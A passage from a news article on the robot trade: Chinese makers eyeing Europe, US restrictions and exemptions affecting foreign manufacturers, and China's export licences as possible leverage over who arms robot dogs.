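Su says many Chinese makers are looking to Europe as their main foreign market. If they send more robots there, European laboratories and companies will probably get a wider choice and lower prices, and European robot makers will face tougher competition. European governments would then have to decide whether they share the US government's security concerns.

Japanese, South Korean and European makers also lose access to the American market for their new models unless they get an exemption or move production. They seem more likely than Chinese companies to get an exemption. In other product categories, most companies that have won conditional approval are from the United States or allied countries, according to Morrison Foerster.

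China's licences could also give Beijing some control over who arms Chinese robots. Officials could refuse an application to send heavy robot dogs to a country at war. But a small robot dog can carry a gun too, and most small ones will need no licence.
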